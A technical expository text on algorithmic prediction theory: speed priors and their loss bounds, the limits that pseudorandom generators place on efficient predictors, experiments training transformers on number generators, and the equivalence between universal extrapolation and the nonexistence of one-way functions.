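
Impagliazzo and Levin describe a version of M in which the universal machine has only S bits of memory. It dominates every source that a randomized program can sample using slightly less than S bits. The difference must grow without limit, but it can grow as slowly as we like. These sources include ones whose probabilities are hard to calculate, which the time-limited mixture leaves out. A randomized algorithm can calculate the memory-limited version's probabilities using memory proportional to S, so the predictor needs only a constant factor more memory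 than the sources it covers.

Limiting memory gives a more elegant theorem but doesn't make the predictor faster. The calculation may take about 2^S steps, because S bits of memory have 2^S possible states. A hundred bits, enough to store about a dozen characters, have about 10^30 states.

Impagliazzo and Levin warn that the result does not carry over if we replace the memory limit with a time limit. A time-limited version of M would have to cover every source that can be sampled within the limit, including pseudorandom generators. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can calculate the probabilities this version of M assigns. The mixture with a clock avoids this problem because each of its members must calculate next-symbol probabilities before the deadline.

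## Speed priors: weighting programs by their running time

The time-limited mixture offers no guarantee for programs that exceed its limit, so someone has to choose the limit in advance. A speed prior avoids this choice by mixing over all programs and giving less weight to longer and slower ones. One speed prior predicts every efficiently computable source with a redundancy that grows only logarithmically with the sequence length. However, calculating its probabilities takes even longer than running the time-limited mixture.

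### Levin's cost and the FAST procedure

Combining length and time requires an exchange rate between them. Leonid Levin proposed adding a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps, so that one extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. The Kt complexity of a string x is the lowest such cost among all programs that print x:

Kt(x) = min (L + log₂ t),

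where L is the program's length and t is the number of steps it takes to print x. A 20-bit program that takes 2^40 steps has a cost of 60. So does a 50-bit program that takes 2^10 steps, or about a thousand.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) describes FAST, a procedure adapted from Levin's search algorithm that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps. A program of L bits that takes t steps to print x therefore prints it in phase i exactly when L + log₂ t is at most i. Both of the programs above first finish in phase 60.

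There are up to 2^L programs of L bits, so the programs of each length use up to 2^i steps in phase i, and the whole phase takes up to i·2^i steps. Every phase restarts all the programs, but this wastes little because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. FAST prints any computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor. For a 20-bit program, the factor is about 2^21, or two million. But FAST also prints every other string that takes it a similar amount of time, so we can't use it to predict anything until we weight its outputs.

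### Two ways to weight a program

Schmidhuber's speed prior, which he published in 2002, halves the weight from each phase to the next. Within a phase, an L-bit program that prints x counts for 2^−L:

S-Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i · (sum of 2^−L over programs that print x in phase i).

We can also sample from this prior. We toss a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps. We then run a universal machine. Each time it reads a new bit of its program, we toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the budget. An L-bit program that takes t steps needs a starting budget of about t·2^L, which has probability about 1/(t·2^L). The coin must also produce the program's L bits, which has probability 2^−L. The program's total weight is therefore about 2^(−2L)/t, which penalizes its length twice.

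Filan and colleagues prove this formula up to a constant factor, and propose a prior in which length counts only once:

S-Kt(x) = sum of 2^−L/t over programs that print x.

Under S-Kt, the two programs whose length in bits plus log₂ running time is 60 have equal weights of 2^−60. Under S-Fast, the 20-bit program has a weight of about 2^−80, roughly a billion times the 50-bit program's weight of about 2^−110.

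S-Kt shares two properties with Schmidhuber's prior. Strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. And if some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, programs that take much longer have a negligible share of the weight when n is large enough, though n may have to be very large. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n² steps. Its weight is 2^−20/n², while all programs that take at least n³ steps have a combined weight of at most 1/n³. The bound guarantees that the faster program outweighs the slower ones once n exceeds 2^20, or about a million.

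### A logarithmic loss bound for S-Kt

Filan and colleagues prove that S-Kt has redundancy O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n, on every source that is estimable in polynomial time. They do this by finding, for each string, one program that is both short and fast enough.

1. Build a decoder. An arithmetic decoder, using the polynomial-time estimates of μ, turns input bits into symbols. Some input of at most −log₂ μ(x) bits, plus a constant, makes it print x.
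2. Bound the decoder's running time. To print n symbols, the decoder calculates about 2n probabilities, each in polynomial time. It also reads the input and compares intervals, which takes time proportional to the input's length. The total is at most g(n) − c·log₂ μ(x) steps, where g is a polynomial and c is a constant.
3. Run the decoder on the universal machine. Describing the decoder adds a fixed number of bits, and simulating it raises the running time to at most some fixed power d. Counting only this program gives S-Kt(x) ≥ a·μ(x)/(g(n) − c·log₂ μ(x))^d, for some constant a > 0.
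4. Take logarithms and average over the source. S-Kt's extra log loss on x is at most a constant plus d·log₂(g(n) − c·log₂ μ(x)). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of −log₂ μ(x) is the source's entropy, which is at most n bits for n binary symbols. The redundancy is therefore at most a constant plus d·log₂(g(n) + c·n), which is O(log n).

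The bound also holds for individual strings. A polynomial-time program can print only fractions with polynomially many digits, so −log₂ μ(x) is at most a polynomial in n whenever μ(x) > 0. S-Kt therefore gives every string x at least μ(x) divided by some polynomial in n. This is slightly weaker than dominance, which would require a constant factor, but the extra loss per symbol still shrinks to zero as n grows.

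The earlier bound on decisions also applies to other loss functions with values between 0 and 1. An informed decision-maker loses at most n over n symbols, so acting on S-Kt's probabilities gives an expected extra loss of order √(n log n) at most. If the sequence is deterministic and correct predictions have zero loss, the informed decision-maker loses nothing and S-Kt makes O(log n) errors.

The hidden constants depend on the source. At a million symbols, the running time of the best program for predicting a source adds about 60 bits to S-Kt's loss bound if the program takes n³ steps, and about 2,000 bits if it takes n^100. The bound also includes the program's length. The time-limited mixture has no term that grows with n, but its guarantee covers only programs within the limit. Vovk's polynomial-time predictor, which Filan and colleagues compare with S-Kt, also needs its limits set in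 advance.

### Extending the bound to samplable sources

Filan and colleagues prove their bound for sources whose probabilities a program can estimate. The same bound for samplable sources follows from the definition of S-Kt by a short derivation.

Take a sampler that turns coin flips into n symbols, and suppose that the universal machine needs at most r(n) steps to run it, where r is a polynomial. If a sequence of m coin flips makes the sampler print x, then an h-bit description of the sampler followed by those m bits is a program for x. Its weight in S-Kt is at least 2^(−h−m)/r(n). The probability of the coin flips themselves is 2^−m, and adding up all the sequences that produce x gives μ(x). Therefore

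S-Kt(x) ≥ 2^−h · μ(x)/r(n).

The extra log loss is at most h + log₂ r(n) bits on every string. If the sampler requires n in advance, the program must also specify n, which adds about 2·log₂ n bits. The total is still O(log n), and the argument doesn't require calculating μ(x).

S-Kt thus covers the earlier sources that print f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. No efficient predictor can keep its extra loss to O(log n) on these sources, so an efficient algorithm for approximating S-Kt could be used to invert one-way functions.

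### Why S-Fast does badly on random data

For S-Fast, the decoder argument gives μ(x)² instead of μ(x), because the length of the decoder's input counts twice. This bounds the redundancy by O(log n) plus the source's entropy. A deterministic sequence has zero entropy, and S-Fast also makes only O(log n) errors on it. The bound is useless for fair coin flips, whose entropy is n bits.

For log loss, the problem lies in S-Fast itself. Each program's weight in S-Fast is at most the square of its weight in Solomonoff's predictor M, up to a constant factor. The sum of the squares of positive numbers is never larger than the square of their sum, so S-Fast(x) is at most a constant times M(x)². Its log loss is therefore at least twice M's, minus a constant. No predictor can average less than n bits of loss on n fair coin flips, so S-Fast averages at least 2n bits minus a constant, while guessing 50–50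 every time gives a loss of only n bits.

Part of this loss arises because S-Fast's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 might fix the problem for fair coins, since the squares of two equal probabilities are still equal, but it wouldn't fix it for biased coins. If S-Fast squared the probabilities at every symbol, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time would give a ratio of 81 to 1, which rescales to a 98.8% chance of heads. The average loss would be 0.65 bits per flip, compared with 0.47 for a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

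Overconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example, choosing sunglasses gives a loss of 1.0 if it rains, and choosing an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 if it is sunny. If the chance of rain is 20%, the umbrella has the lower expected loss, at 0.08 compared with 0.2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them would reduce the apparent chance of rain to 6%, and the sunglasses would look better. But the bound on S-Fast applies to whole strings and does not show that this squaring happens at each symbol.

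In 2016, Filan and colleagues left open whether decisions based on S-Fast have a good loss bound for random sources, though they suspected not. Leike also knew of no guarantee for S-Fast on such sources that year. The question still appears to be open, although researchers continue to use Schmidhuber's definition.

### How long the priors take to compute

FAST can approximate either prior to within any chosen percentage. Filan and colleagues establish these upper bounds on the time required:

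| Data | S-Fast | S-Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n symbols | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| The first n symbols of a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial in n | Exponential in a polynomial in n |

For S-Fast, all the phases after phase k add at most 2^−k to the probability of x, so we can stop when 2^−k is a small enough fraction of the total found so far. Even the least likely string of n symbols has a probability of about 2^(−2n), apart from a polynomial factor, so about 2n phases are enough, or roughly 2^(2n) steps.

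S-Kt takes longer to compute than S-Fast because it gives long programs more weight. After k phases, up to 2^(k+1) programs of k+1 bits may remain unexamined, each with a weight of up to 2^−(k+1)/(k+1). Together they could add 1/(k+1), so the possible error shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. The number of phases can then be exponential in n, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases. S-Fast avoids this problem because it counts program length twice, but this also makes it bad at predicting random data.

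By the diagonal argument, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely on all strings. S-Fast can still be approximated in polynomial time on each polynomial-time sequence, because the program that prints the sequence gives it a fairly high probability, which lets FAST stop early. This is consistent with the diagonal argument because the polynomial depends on the sequence.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. At n = 1000, it takes a million steps, and log₂ of a million is about 20. Because this program exists, S-Kt loses at most 20 + 20 = 40 bits on the thousand symbols and S-Fast loses at most about 40 + 20 = 60, whereas guessing 50–50 would lose 1,000 bits.

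To approximate S-Fast within 10%, FAST needs 64 phases, or about 2 × 10^21 steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than 70,000 years. Yet the calculation is polynomial in n, since doubling n roughly quadruples the number of steps. The number of steps is so large mainly because of the factor of 2^(2L), which is 2^40 here. Running every program of up to 20 bits for a million steps would take about 2 × 10^12 steps, or 35 minutes, but we would need to know both limits in advance.

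Predicting the next symbol requires the probabilities of both continuations. A program can produce the wrong continuation by printing the first n symbols correctly and then switching, but it has to specify n, which takes about 2·log₂ n bits. Because S-Fast counts program length twice, these extra bits lower the program's weight by a factor of n⁴. For n = 1,000, estimating the wrong symbol's probability accurately could therefore take about 10^12 times as long again.

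For S-Kt, the same method needs about 2 × 10^13 phases to estimate the probability of the thousand symbols within 10%, and the number of steps would have about six trillion digits. These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might exist, but no known method makes either prior practical as a benchmark. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version of Schmidhuber's prior that fixes the program length and that a computer can finish calculating. This version's values are not guaranteed to approach those of the full prior.

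### Is the time penalty arbitrary?

Schmidhuber based the prior on the idea that data come from a "Great Programmer" who simulates every possible universe with limited resources and so uses the most efficient method, FAST. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as much computation as the one before, so the prior makes it half as likely. The total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should then be inversely proportional to t. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* presents this as more natural than a polynomial time limit, which it calls "somewhat arbitrary".

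The argument supports some penalty for slow programs, but not this particular one. A programmer with limited resources might well be less likely to run long computations, but the probability could fall as 1/t² or 1/t³ instead. The sampling procedure for S-Fast even has an infinite average running time, because doubling the time budget only halves its probability. That is odd for a prior based on limited resources, and a 1/t² penalty would avoid it.

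In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) restates the condition as requiring the probability to be at most inversely proportional to t. A version of S-Kt with 1/t² in place of 1/t also meets this condition. Only the constants change in the proofs that slow programs lose their influence and that the redundancy is O(log n). In the example above, the loss bound for this version would be 60 bits instead of 40.

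The exponent also depends on the type of computer. Schmidhuber recommends a machine with several work tapes, because a machine with only one can take quadratically longer. A program that takes t steps on the multi-tape machine might take t² steps on the single-tape machine, so a 1/t penalty on the single-tape machine would act like a 1/t² penalty on the multi-tape machine.

The condition doesn't determine how to weight length either. S-Fast and S-Kt both satisfy it, yet only S-Kt has a good loss bound for random sources. Schmidhuber argues that standard loss bounds apply to S-Fast even if the true program is inefficient or runs on a different machine, but he assumes that a machine generates the data deterministically. On this view, even radioactive decay follows a short, fast program that no one has found yet. Ordinary text may not fit that assumption, and a good benchmark shouldn't depend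 on it.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) raises a similar objection to all computable approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg argues that they lose the universality that made the original attractive, and that reasons for choosing one of them look like reasons for an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. More data may not make the choice irrelevant, because Neth shows that two computable approximations can disagree forever.

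Schmidhuber's speed prior has a strong bias of this kind. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares priors by the chance that further search will find a better compression of the data. That chance is close to zero under the speed prior, and the paper calls this prior the most "conservative" of those compared.

The O(log n) bound is a better reason to use S-Kt, because it depends on the class of sources rather than on an assumption about how the universe began. The exact penalty also matters less, since any fixed power of t gives a logarithmic bound. The choice of power still affects the constants, which can determine whether the bound is useful for a sequence of realistic length.

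## Testing for pseudorandom sources that no efficient predictor can match

S-Kt's logarithmic loss bound holds for every samplable source, but no efficient predictor can match it if one-way functions exist. For example, an efficient predictor can do barely better than guessing 50–50 on the output of a pseudorandom generator, even though a predictor with unlimited time could predict almost all of it.

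### What makes a generator pseudorandom

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The output can take at most 2^k values, a tiny fraction of the 2^n possible strings, so anyone with unlimited time could recognize it by trying every seed. The definition of pseudorandomness therefore considers only efficient tests. A test reads a string and either accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of accepting the generator's output, for a random seed, and its probability of accepting n fair coin flips. The generator is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

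Earlier designers checked their generators against a fixed list of statistical tests, such as whether 0s and 1s were about equally common. A generator could pass them all and still fail in a later application. *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* credits Blum, Goldwasser, Micali and Yao with the 1982 idea of requiring a generator to pass every efficient test.

Compression is one such test. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) gives the example of gzip, which hardly ever shortens a random string. It must therefore hardly ever shorten a pseudorandom string either. Otherwise, checking whether gzip shortens a string would be an efficient test that distinguishes pseudorandom strings from random ones with a large advantage.

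The survey chapter *Pseudorandom Generators* explains that these generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If they exist, the seed can be as short as any fixed positive power of n, such as the square root. A proof that they exist would show that P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, an efficient program could check whether some seed produces a given string, and no generator would pass that test.

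### The next-bit test

Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes every efficient test for randomness if it passes the next-bit test. A generator passes the next-bit test if, at every position, no efficient algorithm given the earlier bits can predict the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2.

No efficient predictor can guess the next bit of a pseudorandom generator's output much better than chance. If an efficient predictor guessed bit i correctly with probability 1/2 + e, we could build an efficient test that accepts a string whenever the guess matches its ith bit. The test would accept coin flips exactly half the time, so it would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips with advantage e. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules this out unless e is negligible.

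The converse needs the hybrid argument. Suppose that a test T accepts the generator's output with a probability e higher than it accepts coin flips. *Pseudorandom Generators* turns T into a predictor as follows:

1. For each i from 0 to n, form a hybrid string from the first i bits of the generator's output and n − i coin flips. Hybrid 0 is completely random, and hybrid n is the generator's output.
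2. T's acceptance probability rises by e in total between hybrid 0 and hybrid n. At least one of the n steps must therefore raise it by e/n or more. Suppose this is the step from hybrid i − 1 to hybrid i, which differ only in bit i.
3. To predict bit i, take the i − 1 bits already seen, fill in the rest of the string with coin flips, and run T. If T accepts, guess the value just filled in for bit i. If T rejects, guess the opposite value.

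To see how good this predictor is, let p be T's acceptance probability when the filled-in bit is correct, and q the probability when it is wrong. Hybrid i has acceptance probability p. Hybrid i − 1 has a random bit in position i, so its acceptance probability is (p + q)/2. The difference, (p − q)/2, is at least e/n. The predictor is correct when the filled-in bit is right and T accepts, or when the bit is wrong and T rejects:

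½·p + ½·(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2 ≥ ½ + e/n.

The predictor runs T only once, so it is efficient if T is. Dividing the advantage by n doesn't affect the definition, because a negligible amount multiplied by n is still negligible, but it matters for concrete figures. A test with a 1% advantage on a million bits guarantees only that some bit is predictable with probability 0.50000001. Using that advantage to predict the bit would save about 3 × 10^−16 bits of log loss. *On Beating the Hybrid Argument* (2013) avoids the factor of n in some settings, but a more direct method exists for log loss.

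### A lower bound on log loss

Assigning probability 1/2 to every bit gives a log loss of n bits on any n-bit string. Let Q be an efficient predictor, and define its saving on a string x as n minus its log loss on x. Q saves at least t bits on x exactly when Q(x) ≥ 2^−(n−t). Since Q's probabilities over n-bit strings add up to at most 1, Q can save that much on at most 2^(n−t) of them, which is a fraction 2^−t of the total.

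Checking whether Q saves at least t bits is therefore an efficient test, and coin flips pass it with probability at most 2^−t. If no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from coin flips with an advantage above ε, the output passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε. For example, the chance that Q saves at least 20 bits on the generator's output is at most about one in a million, plus ε.

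*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds up these probabilities to bound the average. The expected number of whole bits saved is the sum, over t from 1 to n, of the probability of saving at least t bits. This comes to at most 1 + nε. Counting only whole bits misses less than one bit, so

expected log loss ≥ n − 2 − nε.

This also applies to a trained network, however long its training took, provided that the generator resists tests that can store as much data as the network's weights contain. The usual definition allows for such tests by letting each one use a stored string of polynomial length.

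Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and no efficient test has an advantage above 2^−40. Then nε is about a millionth of a bit, and an efficient predictor loses at least about 999,998 bits on average. A predictor with unlimited time can run the generator on all 2^256 seeds and mix the results with equal weights. By the dominance argument, it loses at most 256 bits, or slightly more if it also has to identify the generator. Most of that loss comes in the first few hundred symbols, because each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. Once only one seed is left, the rest of the string is certain. A computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to check all of them, which number about 10^77.

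Stored as a file, the million bits take up 125,000 bytes. Anyone who knows the seed can replace the file with the 32-byte seed and a short program that quickly restores it. Without the seed, no practical compressor can be expected to shorten the file by more than a bit or two. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the file has only 256 bits of entropy but contains about a million bits of randomness to an efficient predictor.

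The 2^−40 figure is an assumption about a particular generator, so a bound for a real cipher is only as reliable as the evidence that the cipher resists attack.

### What a model learns from pseudorandom data

Fortnow shows that if an efficiently computable model fits the generator's output at least as well as 50–50 guessing does, the model must be almost identical to 50–50 guessing. The lower bound alone doesn't establish this, because it allows a good model to contain, for example, a complicated partial description of the generator that barely improves the fit.

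The proof compares the model's expected log loss on the generator's output with its expected log loss on coin flips. The first is at most n bits by assumption, and the second is at least n bits because no predictor can do better on average. If the two differed noticeably, we could distinguish the generator's output from coin flips by calculating the model's loss on the string, dividing it by the largest loss the model can have, and accepting with that probability. The two must therefore be almost equal, so both are very close to n. Because its expected loss on coin flips is so close to n, the model must give almost every string a probability close to 2^−n.

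The proof requires a limit on the model's largest loss, because a huge loss on a few strings could change an average without giving an efficient test much to detect. Fortnow notes that standard networks meet this condition because their final step, softmax, never gives any symbol a probability of zero. If a network never gives a bit a probability below 2^−20, its loss on a million bits is at most 20 million bits. If no efficient test has an advantage above 2^−40, the two averages then differ by at most 0.00002 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, even a test with unlimited time could then tell the network's own samples from coin flips with an advantage of at most 0.3%.

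The generator's output looks random only to efficient tests. But if a model learns from this output as well as an efficient model can, the model's own distribution is close to random for every test. For models that give some strings a probability of zero, Fortnow first mixes in a tiny share of 50–50 guessing, then shows that the model's samples are still nearly indistinguishable from coin flips.

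*From Entropy to Epiplexity* reaches a similar conclusion about model size. It defines the epiplexity of data as the length of the efficient program that minimizes the sum of its own length and its expected log loss. For pseudorandom data, the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε bits. Extra weights would add more bits to the program's length than they could remove from its log loss, so by this measure the data contain almost nothing for a network to learn.

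### A fixed seed and the time-limited mixture

These limits seem to contradict the guarantee for the time-limited mixture. A generator that keeps printing bits from one fixed seed produces a deterministic polynomial-time sequence. A mixture that adds one new program per symbol is efficient, and if its time limit is long enough, its loss per symbol on this sequence shrinks toward zero.

Both results are correct, but they apply to sequences of different lengths. A program that contains a typical 256-bit seed is at least 256 bits long, so it enters the mixture only after about 2^256 symbols. After a million symbols, the mixture includes only programs of up to about 20 bits, and its expected loss is about a million bits. A generator whose only memory is those 256 bits must also start repeating itself by symbol 2^256, so the mixture might not include the right program until the sequence has become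 periodic.

The lower bound also holds only on average over seeds. For any particular seed, some efficient predictor has that seed built in and makes no mistakes. But it is useless for almost all other seeds, and no one can find it from the output in a reasonable time.

For the gap to last over an endless sequence, the source must keep drawing fresh seeds of growing length, as the samplers that Nandakumar and colleagues study can do. Hitchcock and Vinodchandran had shown that when memory is limited instead of time, sequences with short programs are always predictable to a corresponding degree. They left open whether the same holds when time is limited, and the result from Nandakumar and colleagues answers that question.

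### Transformers trained on number generators

Many random number generators in everyday software are not pseudorandom in this strict sense. A linear congruential generator, for example, repeatedly replaces a number x with the remainder of ax + c after division by m, called the modulus. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* describes a version with a prime modulus p that prints only the lowest bit of each number. About log₂ p output bits are enough to recover its seed efficiently.

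In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, to predict the next number from such a generator. In the easier task, the modulus was the same in training and testing, but the test sequences used new values of a and c, so the network had to work out the rule from the numbers so far. One layer was enough for m = 2,048. Networks with two layers reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2^32, and the amount of context they needed grew roughly as m^(1/4). In the harder task, the modulus was also new. The networks then needed at least three layers, and the experiments went up to m = 2^16.

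Tao and colleagues also worked out how the networks do it. Take m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 1. The generator prints

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. Odd and even numbers alternate, the remainders after division by 4 repeat every four steps, and the remainders after division by 8 repeat every eight. In general, when m is a power of 2 and the sequence has its full period, the kth-lowest binary digit repeats every 2^k steps. The network looks back by the largest power of 2 that fits in its context, copies the low digits from there, and uses other earlier numbers to predict the high digits. Its accuracy therefore jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

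Permuted congruential generators hide these patterns by shifting, combining and rotating the digits of the hidden number, called the state, and outputting only part of the result. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses one with a 128-bit state by default. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks of up to about 50 million parameters on smaller versions, with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22 and up to 5 billion tokens. The test sequences again used new values of a and c.

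The networks exceeded 90% accuracy after about ½√m numbers, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. When a linear generator with m = 2^16 output only the top bit of each number, a network still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy. A predictor that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% probability to each guess loses an average of 0.29 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1.

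Even so, the networks are far from the best possible predictor. For m = 2^16, there are about 2^45 combinations of a, c and starting state. Six 8-bit outputs contain 48 bits, so a predictor that could try every combination would need only about six outputs, compared with 128 for the network.

Training failed on the larger moduli unless it also used smaller ones. For m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch for 75,000 steps predicted the 640th number with only 4% accuracy. Starting from a network already trained on m = 2^18 fixed most of the problem, and including a few sequences from a smaller generator early in training helped further. The failure came from the training procedure, since a network of the same design could learn the task.

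### Why this says little about cryptography

The networks succeed because these generators have regularities that an efficient program can find. In a linear generator, for example, a low digit always matches the same digit one period earlier, whereas coin flips would match only half the time. Checking for these matches is an efficient test, so a generator with this weakness is not pseudorandom, and the lower bound on log loss does not apply to it.

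The generators in these experiments are also very small. A 22-bit state has only about four million values, so even a well-designed cryptographic generator with a seed of that size would be easy to break by trying every seed. The results don't suggest that the method would work at full size. The context needed is ½√m, and √m is 2^(s/2) for an s-bit state, so every two extra bits of state double the context. If the pattern continued to NumPy's 128-bit generator, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 numbers in its context.

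A conventional attack does far better on that generator. Tao and Barkeshli cite work by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires the multiplier a, which the networks inferred without being given it, but it shows that the generator is insecure whether or not a transformer can learn it.

A network's failure is also weak evidence that a generator is hard to predict, since other networks learned to predict the generator on which some got stuck at m = 2^20. A network that can carry out a generator's steps can't necessarily predict its output. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) analyzes whether transformers can carry out the steps of a linear congruential generator and of the Mersenne Twister, another common design.

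Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographic generators to future work. If such a generator is secure at full size, no training method will get a network's expected loss more than about two bits below that of coin flipping.

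## When efficient prediction of every samplable source would be possible

If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can do well on every samplable source. If they don't exist, an efficient predictor can learn typical samplable sources from their output alone, and under a stronger assumption it can learn all of them. Both results rely on a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor M.

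### The time-bounded universal distribution

The time-bounded universal distribution, Qᵗ, is the distribution of what a universal machine prints within t steps when its program is t fair coin flips. For prediction, let Qᵗ(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. Universal extrapolation means predicting the next symbol by sampling it from Qᵗ given the past symbols.

Take a source with probabilities μ that an s-bit program can sample. The machine's first s coin flips spell out this program with probability 2^−s, and the remaining flips then serve as the program's random input. If t is large enough for the machine to simulate the sampler,

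Qᵗ(x) ≥ 2^−(s+c) · μ(x),

where the constant c depends on the machine. By the dominance argument, the redundancy is at most s + c bits over the whole sequence. Over m rounds, with one symbol per round, that averages (s + c)/m bits per round. As with the time-limited mixture, the total doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

A bound on redundancy also limits the error in most individual predictions. Suppose that s is 1,000, the sequence has a million rounds, and we ignore c. The average redundancy is then 0.001 bits per round, so at most 10% of rounds (counting over random pasts as well as rounds) can have more than 0.01 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted probability of any event in the other 90% is within 6 percentage points of its true probability. In general, keeping the error to at most ε in all but a fraction δ of rounds takes s/(ε²δ) rounds, up to a constant factor.

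Sampling from Qᵗ is easy because we only flip coins and run the machine, but sampling from it given the past x is hard. We could run random programs until one prints x and then see what it prints next. This takes about 1/Qᵗ(x) attempts, which is about 10^30 when x is the result of 100 fair coin flips.

### Extrapolation or cryptography

In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin announced that an efficient algorithm can estimate Qᵗ on typical outputs of every samplable source if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If one-way functions exist, the limits on predicting pseudorandom sources rule out such an algorithm. Conversely, any general method for inverting functions can be turned into a predictor.

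Under the equivalence, the average time that universal extrapolation needs is at most polynomial in the average time needed to invert the hardest one-way function, and vice versa. This relation holds separately at each range of input lengths, so Impagliazzo and Levin conclude that any level of technology permits "either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both".

To estimate Qᵗ(x), we need to know how many of the 2ᵗ possible inputs make the machine print x. Running the machine on all of them would take too long, but we can estimate the number with a hash function, which here means a randomly chosen function that gives every input a label of ℓ bits. The method has three steps:

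1. Pick a random hash function and a random ℓ-bit label. Ask the inverter for an input that has this label and makes the machine print x.
2. Repeat this many times to estimate how often the inverter succeeds. If N inputs print x and N is much smaller than 2^ℓ, few of them share a label, so the success rate is about N/2^ℓ.
3. Start with long labels and shorten them one bit at a time until the success rate passes a small threshold. Multiply that rate by 2^ℓ to estimate N.

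Suppose t is 40 and 2^20 inputs (about a million) print x. With 30-bit labels, the inverter succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If the threshold is 1%, the search stops at 26 bits, where the success rate is about 1.6%, or 1/64. The estimate of N is then 2^26/64 = 2^20, so Qᵗ(x) is about 2^−20. The same procedure gives an estimate for x followed by a 1, and dividing that by the estimate for x gives the probability that the next bit is 1.

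An inverter exists because the machine's output, the label and the hash function are all easy to compute from the input, and we assume that every such function is easy to invert on typical inputs. But "typical" here means likely to be printed by the universal machine, whereas the data come from an unknown source. By dominance, if the method fails on a set of strings with probability p under Qᵗ, that set has probability at most 2^(s+c)·p under the source. We can make p much smaller than 2^−s, but this may take time polynomial in 2^s. For a fixed source, 2^s is a constant, but for s = 1,000 that constant is about 10^301.

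Impagliazzo and Levin left the details to a "final paper". More than thirty years later, Hirahara and Nanashima could find no published proof, so they wrote one in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), basing it on a construction in Impagliazzo's doctoral thesis. They also formally defined universal extrapolation and worked out what it implies for machine learning.

### What else becomes learnable

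Their algorithm needs about s/(ε²δ) rounds, the same as ideal extrapolation up to a constant factor. An earlier algorithm by Naor and Rothblum needed about s/(ε⁴δ²), which for the example above is a billion rounds instead of a million. It also required knowledge of how the source worked, apart from its secret, and it selected the round in which to make its prediction. The new algorithm doesn't require that knowledge and succeeds in most rounds.

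Hirahara and Nanashima proved that several learning tasks are possible on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. One is distributional learning, which means producing a generator from independent samples. Another is agnostic learning, in which the learner sees labeled examples and must predict new labels nearly as well as the best rule in some class, even if no rule is perfect. Even an algorithm that chooses its own examples and predicts labels only slightly better than chance would rule out one-way functions.

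Universal extrapolation does not solve agnostic learning directly. If two thirds of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, always predicting 1 is right 67% of the time, but sampling a label from the correct distribution is right only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9). Sampling many predictions and taking the most common one fixes this. A more careful analysis shows that this method needs about s/ε² examples, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

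### Computational depth and the average-case guarantee

The factor of 2^s in the running time is a worst case. The actual time depends on a quantity called computational depth:

depth(x) = −log₂ Qᵗ(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, however long it takes. The depth is roughly the number of extra bits that the time limit adds to the description of x. Among random programs that print x, a share of about 2^−depth do so within t steps.

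A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow too, since the generator and its seed form a short, fast program. A deep string can be printed by a short program, but only after a very long time. If a 100-bit program takes far more than t steps to print a string, and the string's code length under Qᵗ is 1,000 bits, its depth is 900.

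The 2023 algorithm runs in time polynomial in 2^d, where d is the depth of the secret information in the source, such as a key. Efficient programs rarely produce deep strings. A sampler that runs within t steps outputs a string of depth more than k with probability at most about t·2^−k. For a million steps and a depth of 60, this bound is about one in a trillion, up to a constant factor.

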